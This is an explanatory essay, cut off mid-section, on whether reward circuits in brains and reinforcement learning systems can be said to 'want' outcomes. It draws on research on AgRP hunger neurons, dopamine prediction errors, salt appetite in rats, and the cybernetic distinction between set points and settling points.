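# Whether reward circuits have goals or are merely input-output mechanisms

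## Reward functions, reward circuits and what "wants" could mean

In reinforcement learning, a mechanism scores what a system has just done with a number, called the reward, and the system then changes so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots this way. Many neuroscientists think animal brains learn similarly, with circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem doing the scoring, although they disagree about how far the similarity goes.

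People say that the brainstem "wants" you to eat, or that a robot's reward function "wants" the room tidy. Asterisk's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* covers the brain theory of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. The essay describes a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that sets the goals for the part of the brain that learns. In the sixth part of *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes calls the same subsystem a hardcoded input-output machine. To choose between the two descriptions, we need a clear picture of what a reward mechanism does and some idea of what the word "wants" would add.

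### A robot that tidies a room

A robot is in a room with a box, and there is a cup, a book and a sock on the floor. Its reward is 1 each time an item lands in the box and 0 at every other moment. This rule is the *reward function*, and the number it gives at a particular moment is the *reward signal*. If the robot puts all three items in the box, the rule produces a long string of 0s with three 1s in it.

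The robot also has a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper, based on the camera image and the gripper's position. Its *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. The value is higher when a cup is in the gripper, an arm's length from the box, than when the cup is under the bed, although the reward at both moments is 0. The *learner* is the system that the reward signal changes. Here it is the control program, which contains the policy and the value function and adjusts both.

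*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a long technical survey, gives the standard notation. The reward function R(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s, and the value of a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it under the current policy. Most versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ (gamma), for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore gives the robot's designer a simple way to favour quick tidying.

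The reward function "1 for each item in the box" doesn't mention wheels, grippers or the way round the sofa. The learner has to find all that by trial and error, and what it finds goes into the policy. So a reward function can be very short and still determine what training produces. Byrnes's example, in *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design*, is AlphaZero, a program that learns board games with a reward of +1 for a win and –1 for a loss. Swapping the two numbers makes the same program get better at losing, until it is superhuman at what amounts to a different game. People probably credit reward functions with desires partly because editing one line can reverse what the whole system learns to do.

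A rule does nothing until a physical mechanism, such as neurons or a processor running code, carries it out. That mechanism is the *reward circuit*, and claims about wanting make most sense as claims about the circuit.

### The prediction error

Many learners adjust themselves by comparing what happened with what the value function had estimated. The difference is the *reward prediction error*. Leaving out the discount for simplicity, it is:

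reward prediction error = (reward now + value now) – previous value

Some invented numbers for the robot:

| What happens | Reward now | Value now | Previous value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup goes into the box, with one easy item left | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| The last item drops in from just above the box | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The camera picks up a sock under the bed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
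| The book slips behind the sofa | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | –0.6 |

With the cup and one other item still loose, the value function estimated the reward to come at only 1.2, because the robot often drops things. When the cup goes in, the learner receives a reward of 1 and the estimate for the remaining item is 0.9. The total of 1.9 is 0.7 higher than the earlier estimate, so the learner raises its estimate for situations like the earlier one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves by a tenth of the error, from 1.2 to 1.27. In Murphy's notation the update is V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) – V(s)], where s is the old situation, s′ the new one, r the reward and η (eta) the learning rate. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, including the discount γ that the example left out. In actor-critic designs, the prediction error also adjusts the policy, making an action more likely if it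 turned out better than estimated.

Reward and prediction error can each occur without the other. When an item drops into the box from just above it, the reward is the full 1, but the estimates don't change. Seeing a sock under the bed brings no reward but produces a prediction error of +0.5.

The distinction matters for brains too, since people often call dopamine the brain's reward signal. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. As Byrnes recounts in *Big Picture of Phasic Dopamine*, unexpected juice produced a burst of dopamine. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst came at the light instead of at the juice. If no juice followed the light, dopamine fell below its usual level when the juice was due.

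If the juice has a reward of 1, the formula yields the same pattern. Surprise juice gives (1 + 0) – 0 = +1. The light gives (0 + 1) – 0 = +1, because it brings no reward but raises the value. Expected juice gives (1 + 0) – 1 = 0, and missing juice gives (0 + 0) – 1 = –1. Peter Dayan and Read Montague saw the connection, and the resulting 1997 paper became foundational in the field.

The simple algorithm does not fit the dopamine responses perfectly. It does not predict that the response to the light grows faster during training than the response to the juice fades. Some dopamine neurons also fire at unpleasant events. But if this interpretation is roughly right, the dopamine bursts carry the prediction error, and whatever scores juice as good is upstream of the dopamine neurons.

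### What is left after training

When training stops and the robot goes to a customer, the policy goes with it, but the reward function usually stays in the training program. The reward signal stops, and so do the prediction errors.

Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that a model in training never receives its reward the way a dog receives a biscuit. In an ordinary training run, the model acts its way through a batch of episodes, and the reward function then scores them. An algorithm called gradient descent uses the scores to alter the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, so that well-scored actions become more likely. The model carries forward only the altered parameters.

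There are exceptions, and they matter to the question of what goals a trained system has. In Q-learning, a common method, the policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the value estimates stay in use after training. Model-based methods can learn an estimate of the reward function and plan with it, so that estimate remains in the trained system. A designer can also give the policy the reward as an additional input, though common methods do not.

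AI systems generally stop learning when their training ends, as Asterisk notes, but an animal's brain keeps learning and its reward circuits keep scoring. Asking what a reward circuit wants therefore means asking about a part that still runs in the mouse but may no longer exist in the robot.

### What the word could add

A description of a reward circuit need not mention a goal. It can list the circuit's output for each input: 1 if the item is in the box, 0 otherwise. If the circuit has internal states that change over time, the list must include them too. Such an *input-output description* doesn't show whether the circuit has goals. In principle, mice and people have one as well, and few would conclude that people want nothing. Saying that a circuit "wants" something adds a claim that goes beyond the list, and "wants" can mean at least four different things.

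Someone who says a reward circuit "wants" an outcome may mean that the circuit corrects for disturbances, so that when something disrupts the outcome, the circuit's output changes in a way that restores it. Similarly, a person who wants tea and finds the kettle broken boils the water in a pan. Testing this claim about a circuit requires interfering with the outcome and observing how the circuit responds.

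Or the claim may be about *prediction*. If we assume that the circuit aims at a certain outcome, we might be able to predict what it will do in situations nobody has listed, or make the same predictions from a much shorter description. Like any hypothesis, the goal is justified if it helps in these ways, and unjustified if a plain list of responses does just as well.

Claims about what a part is "for" usually refer to its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why evolution kept them. Saying that a circuit wants an outcome can likewise mean that selection, whether by evolution, an engineer or a training process, kept the circuit because it produced that outcome. This can be true even of a circuit that is failing, just as pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped.

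On another reading, which depends on *representation*, a circuit wants an outcome if one of its signals stands for that outcome, so that there is a fact about what would fulfil the signal or make it mistaken. A shopping list with "milk" on it, for example, specifies an outcome and stays unfulfilled until there is milk in the bag. Correlation alone is not enough, because the rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age but cannot be unfulfilled.

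In people, these four things usually occur together. If the kettle breaks, a thirsty person who wants tea boils water in a pan, and a friend can predict this without knowing the person's kitchen habits. The person can also say what would satisfy the thirst, and evolutionary history explains why people feel thirst. This is presumably why we use a single word for all four.

In other cases they do not occur together. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, although no process selected it for doing so and it has no signals of any kind. The blink reflex presumably survived because it protects the eye, but a puff of air triggers it and it involves no check on whether the eye is now safe. Someone who already knows that a puff causes a blink can predict little or nothing more by adding that the reflex wants to protect the eye. A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank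 but does nothing to fill it.

So evidence for one of the claims does not carry over to the others. For example, even if evolution selected a circuit because it got animals to eat, it does not follow that the circuit will correct for an obstacle by finding another way when the usual one is blocked. A given circuit may well do this, but that has to be tested.

When a mouse crosses its cage to a food pellet, what wants the pellet might be a small group of neurons, the brain or the mouse. Textbook reinforcement learning assigns the goal to the agent, the system that acts. Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises expected reward, and cites Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal that the agent receives. Murphy remarks that whether the hypothesis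 is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if it is true, it applies to the system that receives the reward, not to the mechanism that sends it.

The notation also doesn't settle where the agent ends and the environment begins. In one of Murphy's diagrams, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, whereas in the usual formalism, the Markov decision process, the reward comes from the environment. The tidying robot fits both descriptions with the same wiring and behaviour, so whether a circuit has a goal cannot depend on where we draw the agent's boundary.

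### Two cases

The biological case is a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after the agouti-related protein they make. They become active when an animal is short of energy, and switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching them on also makes a well-fed mouse drink more of a saccharin solution, which is sweet but has no calories. Earlier work cited in the paper ties the neurons to reward more directly, because eating released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, when the neurons were switched on.

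In the artificial case, an imaginary robot with a chemical sensor is trained using the line `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0`. At each step, this line reads a true-or-false value and returns a number, and training never changes it. *Shard Theory*, an essay on how people come to have values, describes a rough biological counterpart in which sugar from a lollipop touches a baby's taste buds and triggers reinforcement circuitry fixed in advance by the genome.

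## First step: describe what the circuit receives and what it sends

The line of code that gives a reward for sugar can be described in one sentence by its input and output, but any circuit in a mouse needs a longer description. Neuroscientists can now switch a single type of neuron on or off, and record its activity while the mouse looks for food and eats. For AgRP neurons, this work has produced a long and fairly reliable list of inputs and outputs, though a few are still disputed.

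### Which cells the phrase covers

The term "brainstem reward circuit" usually covers cells that do different jobs. Some detect things that matter to the body. The gustatory nucleus, low in the brainstem, processes taste. The parabrachial nucleus, further up, handles pain and signals from the gut. The arcuate nucleus, which strictly speaking is just above the brainstem in the hypothalamus, contains the AgRP neurons and receives hormones that vary with the body's energy reserves. The midbrain dopamine neurons, also in the brainstem, send a learning signal to much of the rest of the brain.

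Grouping these cells under one name causes trouble because they can respond differently to the same event. When an animal fully expects a sip of sugar water, its dopamine neurons may barely react, while the cells that process taste respond as usual. So the statement "the reward circuit responds to sugar" would be true of only some of these cells.

AgRP neurons detect a need. Their activity changes how rewarding food is, so they supply one input to whatever mechanism computes reward. Nothing suggests that they compute a reward signal by themselves, so they are a reward circuit only in a loose sense, if at all.

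### The hunger neurons as a table

In the third part of *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes compares the hunger circuit to a piece of company software that carries out a list of tasks whenever a condition holds. The condition is under-nourishment, and the tasks include producing the feeling of hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food and making the animal less sensitive to pain. The table also includes effects reported in *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions of AgRP neurons*. Most of the inputs come from two sets of recordings in mice, reported in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) and *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger* (Beutler, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

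| Direction | Signal or function | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In | Ghrelin, a stomach hormone that rises during a fast | Activity starts to rise within a minute |
| In | Leptin, a hormone from body fat | Activity falls, but only over hours |
| In | Peptide YY, a gut hormone that rises after eating | Activity falls slowly and stays down |
| In | Cholecystokinin and serotonin from the gut | Activity falls within minutes, then recovers |
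| In | Sight and smell of food | Activity falls within seconds if the mouse is hungry |
| Out | Feeding | The mouse searches for food and eats more |
| Out | Pain | Sensitivity falls |
| Out | Heat production | Brown fat, a tissue that burns energy for warmth, burns less |
| Out | Blood sugar | The body responds less to insulin |
| Out | Fertility and growth | Both decrease |

When Beutler and colleagues injected leptin, the neurons' activity did not change at first. It also did not change after an injection of GLP-1, the gut hormone that the newer weight-loss drugs imitate. Leptin is the entry most likely to surprise someone who learned the older view that these neurons simply track hormones in the blood. A hormone can suppress appetite without acting quickly on these cells, so evidence that it reduces eating is not enough to put it in the input rows.

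### Switching the neurons on and off

The evidence for the outputs comes mostly from artificially activating neurons. In *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011) gave AgRP neurons an engineered receptor that responds to an otherwise inert drug. They injected the drug during the day, when mice with plenty of food rarely eat. Over the next half hour, the mice ate nearly four times as much as controls. Their energy use dropped for about eight hours. Mice injected twice a day for five days gained 4.6 grams, including 2.9 grams of fat.

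After the injections stopped, the mice ate less than usual and returned to their old weight within five days. Krashes and colleagues take this as strong support for a set point for body weight, but that claim needs a separate test.

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte and colleagues activated neurons with light instead of a drug. Activating only 800 AgRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew with the number of neurons activated and with the frequency and duration of the light pulses. The mice ate rather than drank, and needed no training, which suggests that at least part of the route from these neurons to eating is innate.

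Silencing the neurons has the opposite effect. Mice eat less at the start of the night, their usual mealtime, and adult mice that lose the neurons may starve. But in earlier experiments that Krashes and colleagues cite, mice that lost them as newborns grew up with almost normal metabolism. Presumably other circuits took over. The table therefore describes what these cells do in an ordinary adult brain.

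### What happens when food appears

Chen and colleagues recorded the neurons using a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Percentages from this method are changes in brightness averaged over many cells, so a minority of cells could be behaving differently. An injection of ghrelin raised the brightness by 71%.

When the researchers gave a pellet of chow to mice that had gone without food overnight, activity dropped almost at once and was 37% lower after five minutes. They had expected it to fall gradually as the mice ate, but on average 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect, as did chow in mice that had been eating freely. Peanut butter lowered activity more than chow did, by 54% in hungry mice and 24% in fed ones. When the researchers took the chow away after two minutes,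 activity rose again, but much more slowly than it had fallen.

Beutler and colleagues then asked what makes the drop last. Chocolate in a cage, which the mouse could see and smell but not eat, reduced activity by 20% after five minutes, but most of the effect was gone after twenty. Next they pumped food straight into the stomach, so the mouse couldn't see, smell or taste it. A liquid diet lowered activity and kept it low, whereas water had no effect. Sugar, fat and protein had similar effects when the calories were equal, and more calories caused a bigger drop.

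We might describe the circuit without saying that it "wants" anything. Its activity rises during a fast. It drops within seconds when food appears, then stays low if calories reach the gut and slowly rises again if they don't. While activity is high, the mouse looks for food, burns less energy and feels less pain. The description has to include the mouse's recent history, because the same pellet has a large effect on a hungry mouse and almost none on a fed one.

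Researchers often go further than this. Chen and colleagues write that the neurons anticipate the effect of a meal and adjust their activity in advance. A finding from Beutler's experiments supports this view. The more activity fell when a mouse saw chow, the more the mouse ate in the next twenty minutes, and the drop accounted for 36% of the variation in eating. This is good evidence of a correlation, which belongs in the description, but "anticipate" adds a claim about what the activity stands for.

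It is also unclear from the timing how the neurons make the mouse eat, since they go quiet before the first bite. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), found that a burst of stimulation before food arrives is enough to make mice eat for tens of minutes afterwards. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical that AgRP neurons release. The outputs can therefore outlast the activity that caused them, so a list that paired each input only with behaviour at the same moment would miss the connection.

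### Does the activity reward or punish?

The entry that matters most for learning is also the most disputed. Betley and colleagues, in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), tested whether mice like having their AgRP neurons active. When they paired activation with a particular flavour or part of the cage, the mice came to avoid it. When they instead quietened the neurons in hungry mice, the mice came to prefer the paired flavours and places. This fits everyday experience, since hunger is unpleasant and relief from it is rewarding. It also suggests that the neurons could teach an animal to prefer whatever reduces their activity.

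In the 2016 follow-up, however, experimenters stimulated the neurons before giving food, and mice came to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation. Both results can be true. Hunger may be unpleasant when there is nothing to eat, while hunger just before a meal makes the meal better. If so, the table entry for AgRP activity would be better if it gave the effect on learning separately for activity with and without food to follow, instead of calling the activity simply "punishing" or "rewarding".

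### The rats that suddenly liked salt

Bodily need can also instantly change the value of something an animal has learned to hate. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats learned to avoid a metal lever. The lever slid out of the wall just before a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea entered their mouths. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats sodium-deficient, which they had never been before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not yet tasted salt while deficient, so they had had no chance to learn that it was now pleasant.

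A simple version of reinforcement learning gets this wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the salty squirt is worth –1 to a normal rat and +1 to a rat short of sodium. After training, the rat's value estimate for the lever is –1. Losing sodium doesn't change the estimate, because only a prediction error can do that. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first squirt in the new state would raise the estimate from –1 to –0.8, and it would take seven squirts to get above zero, whereas the real rats needed none.

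The obvious repair is to store what the lever predicts separately from how good that is:

value of the lever = salt expected × present worth of salt

If the rat expects one unit of salt, the value is 1 × –1 = –1 on an ordinary day and 1 × 1 = +1 when its sodium is low. The value changes even though the rat has learned nothing new about the lever. *Reward Bases* (Millidge et al., 2024) describes a similar model, which learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, and weights the values by current need.

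An input-output description has to include need as an input, and need can act after learning has finished. Someone who had studied the rats only when they had enough salt would have expected them to keep avoiding the salt lever, and would have been wrong the next day, when they were short of salt. The experiment does not show which cells do the multiplication. Robinson and Berridge found raised activity in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, but also in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and part of the prefrontal cortex.

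### Byrnes's two subsystems

In Byrnes's theory, the *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The *steering subsystem* is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of what it does. On this view, the learning subsystem would store the fact that the lever predicts salt, and circuits in the steering subsystem would determine how good salt is at the moment.

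The theory limits what can appear in the input column. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that the genome can't wire this reaction to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent birds, because the cortex learns its patterns from scratch and those neurons aren't fixed in advance. So the steering subsystem needs its own, cruder sensory systems, such as the superior colliculus for vision. By the same reasoning, a hypothalamic circuit can't take "debt" or "soy sauce" as an input unless some mechanism connects the learned concept to the circuit.

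Byrnes proposes such a mechanism. In Asterisk's summary, circuits called Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do and send those predictions back to it. If he is right, a hardwired circuit receives some signals whose meaning changes over a lifetime.

The newest evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum have huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types, which repeat from one area to the next. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types. In their explanation, a learning system grows by copying the same units, as an artificial network does when engineers add parameters, while a system of innate rules needs special parts for each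 rule.

This is decent evidence that evolution built the two regions in different ways, but weaker evidence about reward. One of Chen and Macosko's examples of an innate rule is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in order without letting food into the airway. Swallowing would need special cells even if the brain had no reward signal. The cell counts are therefore not enough to support their further claim that the steering subsystem "is the organism's reward function" and "provides the goal". Byrnes himself says that sending signals to the learner is only one of the subsystem's tasks, and that it can also act directly, as when the mouse runs from the dark shape.

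Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has a reward function in the engineer's sense. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where Does Value Come From?*, point out that an engineer supplies an artificial agent's reward from outside, whereas an animal has to generate its own from what it senses. They favour theories in which animals compare their current internal state with a desired one along several dimensions and try to reduce the difference. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*, question whether the brain computes values on a common scale, since an animal could learn what to do without them.

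These objections are reasons not to say "the reward function of the mouse" as if someone had found it. They apply much less to the table of hunger neurons, because its entries come from injections, recordings and meals, and would still be valid even if no single number in the brain served as reward.

### What dopamine neurons send

The output of the dopamine neurons is harder to describe. In the standard account, their bursts carry a single number, the reward prediction error. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) accept that much research fits this account, but object that few studies have tested one of its assumptions, that dopamine plays no part in learning about features of a reward that don't affect its value.

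In an experiment by Takahashi and colleagues (2017), which Kahnt and Schoenbaum cite, rats expected milk of one flavour and got another that they liked just as much. If both flavours are worth 1, the error in value is 1 – 1 = 0, so dopamine neurons that signal only this error should not respond to the switch, but they did. Kahnt and Schoenbaum conclude from this and other studies in rats and humans that the signal carries much more information than an error in value.

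Other researchers give dopamine a different role. Coddington and colleagues (2023) argue that it adjusts the learning rate instead of supplying the prediction error, so it controls how much the animal learns rather than what it learns. Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its likely cause. Both proposals predict a burst for unexpected juice, so the classic juice experiments can't distinguish between them.

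More recent findings are mixed. The Transmitter's *Reward system* news page includes a report that part of the reward-learning algorithm is hardwired into the dopamine circuit, which supports the standard account. It also includes a report that some dopamine neurons respond to movement and push mice towards their routine choices, which looks more like a signal for habit than for reward. Both reports could be right if different dopamine neurons do different things. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk, and each sends its signal to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre.

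Until researchers settle what dopamine neurons signal, the safest way to describe such a neuron's output is to report the measurement, such as a burst of firing after unexpected juice. The claim that the neuron sends a reward prediction error is a well-supported theory about that measurement.

### Drawing the boundary too wide

Observers can easily credit a circuit with something that the rest of the animal did. Krashes and colleagues trained mice for five days to poke their noses into a hole, giving them one pellet for each poke. Then they raised the number of pokes required for a pellet to four, then seven, and so on, until the mouse gave up. Well-fed mice with active AgRP neurons kept going about as long as mice that had fasted for a day. In another test, the experimenters took the food away after activating the neurons. The mice ran about for hours, dug vigorously and returned to the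 place where the food normally was. When there was food in the cage, they did not do this extra running.

In five days of training without the drug, the mouse learned that a poke produces a pellet, and by living in the cage it learned where the food used to be. The AgRP neurons learned neither of these things. They supplied a signal that made the mouse use what it had learned. Saying that the neurons search for food and work hard to get it would therefore credit them with what the mouse does. The mouse seeks food flexibly and persistently, but that isn't evidence that its AgRP neurons are flexible. Their firing rises with ghrelin and falls when food appears.

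The input side has the same problem. AgRP neurons can't detect a pellet directly, so signals about it must reach them through other cells. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking across multiple timescales* notes that they receive connections from several other parts of the brain, as well as hormones. Some of this input seems to depend on learning. When Chen and colleagues first gave mice chocolate, AgRP activity fell with a time constant of 40 seconds (the time to complete about 63% of the drop). By the fourth time, the time constant was 17 seconds. The improved recognition of chocolate may well happen outside the AgRP neurons, even though it shows up in their activity.

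### Naming an input after what usually comes with it

A description of the tongue's sweet taste cells should say that they "detect sweetness" rather than "detect nutrition", or better still, list the molecules that trigger their response. Sweet things usually contain calories, and *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification* calls sweet taste a symbol of a calorie-rich diet. But the cells also respond to saccharin, which has no calories.

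We can find the right name for an input by separating things that normally occur together and seeing which one the circuit follows. When Beutler and colleagues pumped ordinary sugars into the stomach, AgRP activity fell, but the calorie-free sweetener sucralose had no effect. So in the gut, unlike on the tongue, "responds to calories" is much more accurate than "responds to sweetness". It still isn't quite right as a description of the input to the AgRP neurons themselves, because the brain receives hormones and nerve signals that calories normally set off. Injections of the hormones cholecystokinin or peptide YY lower the neurons' activity without any calories.

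The same care applies to `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0`. A programmer chose the name `sugar_detected`, and the line would work the same way if the variable were called `x`. If the chemical sensor also reacts to saccharin, the line sets `reward` to 1 for saccharin too.

Misnaming a circuit's input can prejudge whether the circuit has goals. If the circuit is described as detecting nutrition, it already seems to aim at nutrition, and its response to saccharin, which is sweet but not nutritious, looks like an error. The same response looks normal if the circuit is described as detecting sweetness. There may be good reasons to call the response an error, but they must be independent of the label.

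## Does the circuit correct for disturbances to an outcome?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one.

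*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that a torpedo homing in on a ship moves towards a final state, whereas the hands of a clock do not, even though the clock's designer had a purpose. If the ship turns, the torpedo changes how it steers according to the size and direction of its error. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, in which a system's distance from a goal state controls its behaviour in a way that reduces the distance.

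The thermostat has since become the standard example. Set to 20°C, it switches the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for more of each hour and the room stays at about 20°C. A heater on a timer might keep the room just as warm on an ordinary day, but it would not run longer with the window open. We need to disturb the temperature to find out which kind of heater we have.

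The answer can also depend on how long we observe the circuit, because one that fails to correct within a second might correct within a day. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight, so it misses if the frog jumps at the last moment. Rosenblueth and his co-authors still count the strike as purposeful, because signals from the frog guided the snake before the strike began.

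### Balls in bowls and goals nobody reaches

A ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, which also looks like correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball because they require purposeful behaviour to be "active", meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. But they class a bird's soaring flight as passive by the same rule, even though the bird may well be flying to a particular place, so energy seems to be the wrong criterion.

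Tilting the bowl and keeping it tilted is more revealing. The ball comes to rest at the new lowest point, and nothing moves it back to the old one. But with the window open, the thermostat brings the room back to 20°C by running the heater longer.

Another objection is that a system can have a goal it never reaches. If the boiler is broken, for example, a thermostat may never get the room above 12°C. A person searching for a unicorn is a harder case, because no unicorn exists to send a signal that could correct the search. The 1943 paper says that purposeful behaviour needs "signals from the goal", which describes a torpedo better than it describes this search.

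A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on the dial, and the setting exists whether or not the room ever reaches 20°C. This suggests that the test should be whether the output depends on the gap between the two, rather than whether the gap closes. The 1943 paper describes people with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They spill the water even though they are trying to drink it. The unicorn hunter also needs an inner description of a unicorn, and whether a circuit has anything like that is a question about representation.

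### Set points and settling points

Suppose a tank gains 10 units of water and loses a tenth of its contents every hour. At 100 units, it loses as much as it gains, so the level is steady. If someone pours in another 50 units, the tank at first loses 15 an hour while still gaining 10, so the level falls back towards 100. An observer might conclude that the tank is aiming at 100.

Now the leak doubles, so the tank loses a fifth of its contents every hour. In the first hour it loses 20 units and gains 10, which leaves 90. The level then falls to 82, then 75.6, and settles at 50, where the leak again equals the inflow of 10 units an hour. The old level of 100 was a *settling point*, a level at which two opposing processes balanced, and nothing in the tank represented or restored it.

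A controller with a *set point* of 100 instead compares the actual level with that target and opens the valve further when the level is too low. After the leak doubles, it raises the inflow to 20 units an hour. The level returns to 100, where the loss is also 20 units an hour.

Not every controller with a set point gets all the way back, as Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, points out. In a *proportional* controller, the correction is a fixed multiple of the error, so it would vanish if the error did. Say the valve adds 0.3 units an hour for every unit below the target:

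inflow = 10 + 0.3 × (100 – level)

With the doubled leak, this tank settles at 80, where it gains and loses 16 units an hour. To return it to 100, a controller must keep increasing its correction for as long as the error lasts, which engineers call *integral* control.

| Disturbance | Plain leaky tank | Proportional controller | Integral controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pours in 50 units | Returns to 100 | Returns to 100 | Returns to 100 |
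| The leak doubles and stays doubled | Settles at 50 | Settles at 80 | Returns to 100 |
| Someone then repairs the leak | Returns to 100 | Returns to 100 | Returns to 100 |

Only the lasting disturbance separates the three, and even that has a limit. The formula for the proportional controller is the same as:

inflow = 40 – 0.3 × level

The target of 100 has disappeared. A float that gradually closes the valve as the water rises would behave exactly this way, even though nobody had set a target. So if a tank settles at 80, we can't tell from the water level whether it has a set point, and we would have to open the tank and look for one.

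### Does body weight have a set point?

David Wirtshafter and John Davis made this argument about body weight in 1977. In their model, tasty food stimulates eating with strength s, and weight gain suppresses eating with strength h. When the food gets tastier, the animal gains weight until the gain reaches s/h. It then resists being fattened or starved away from this new weight, although the model contains no target weight.

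Rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus fit this model well. They normally become much heavier than other rats, but if their food is unappetising enough, they maintain the same weight as healthy rats. Lowering s explains this directly, whereas Geary says the set-point model does not readily explain it. But people with obesity find it hard to keep weight off after losing it, and Geary thinks a changed set point explains this more simply. One model of weight in mice combines both ideas. In it, the mouse defends a set point only when it is dangerously thin, and otherwise its weight settles without one.

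Wirtshafter and Davis also argued that a set point would have to be a neural process, so belief in one would be justified only if that process were found. Geary wrote in 2018 that nobody had found it. Reviewers of human weight research still discuss set points, settling points and mixtures of the two. Some reply that the set point moves. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* describes evidence that it can shift upwards after prolonged overeating. But a set point that follows body weight is hard to distinguish from a settling point.

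The five-day experiment by Krashes and colleagues is good evidence of negative feedback but little evidence of a set point. They took the mice's return to their old weight after the injections as strong support for a set point. But activating the AgRP neurons for five days was a temporary disturbance, and the plain leaky tank also returns to its old level after a temporary disturbance.

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a series by the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold, puts set points at the centre of psychology. It describes the mind as a collection of "governors", each of which compares a signal such as energy reserves with a target and sends out the error. In a reply to the series, Byrnes agrees that the AgRP neurons are part of a feedback control system, but answers "kinda, but not really per se" on whether the system has a set point, a comparator and an error signal. A note added in July 2026 recommends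 the literature on settling points, in particular Berridge's review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004), which covers both set points and settling points.

Byrnes's answer seems right on present evidence. The neurons receive several signals, some acting in seconds and others over hours. Researchers have not found a stored target that the neurons compare with any of these signals.

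### Reward as movement towards a bodily target

Some theories define reward in terms of a set point. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that bodily needs produce drives, such as hunger, and that whatever reduces a drive is rewarding. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, drives and drive reduction dominated thinking about motivation for much of the period from 1900 to the 1970s.

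Juechems and Summerfield favour a modern version called homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning. The reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the body closer to its desired state:

reward = distance before – distance after

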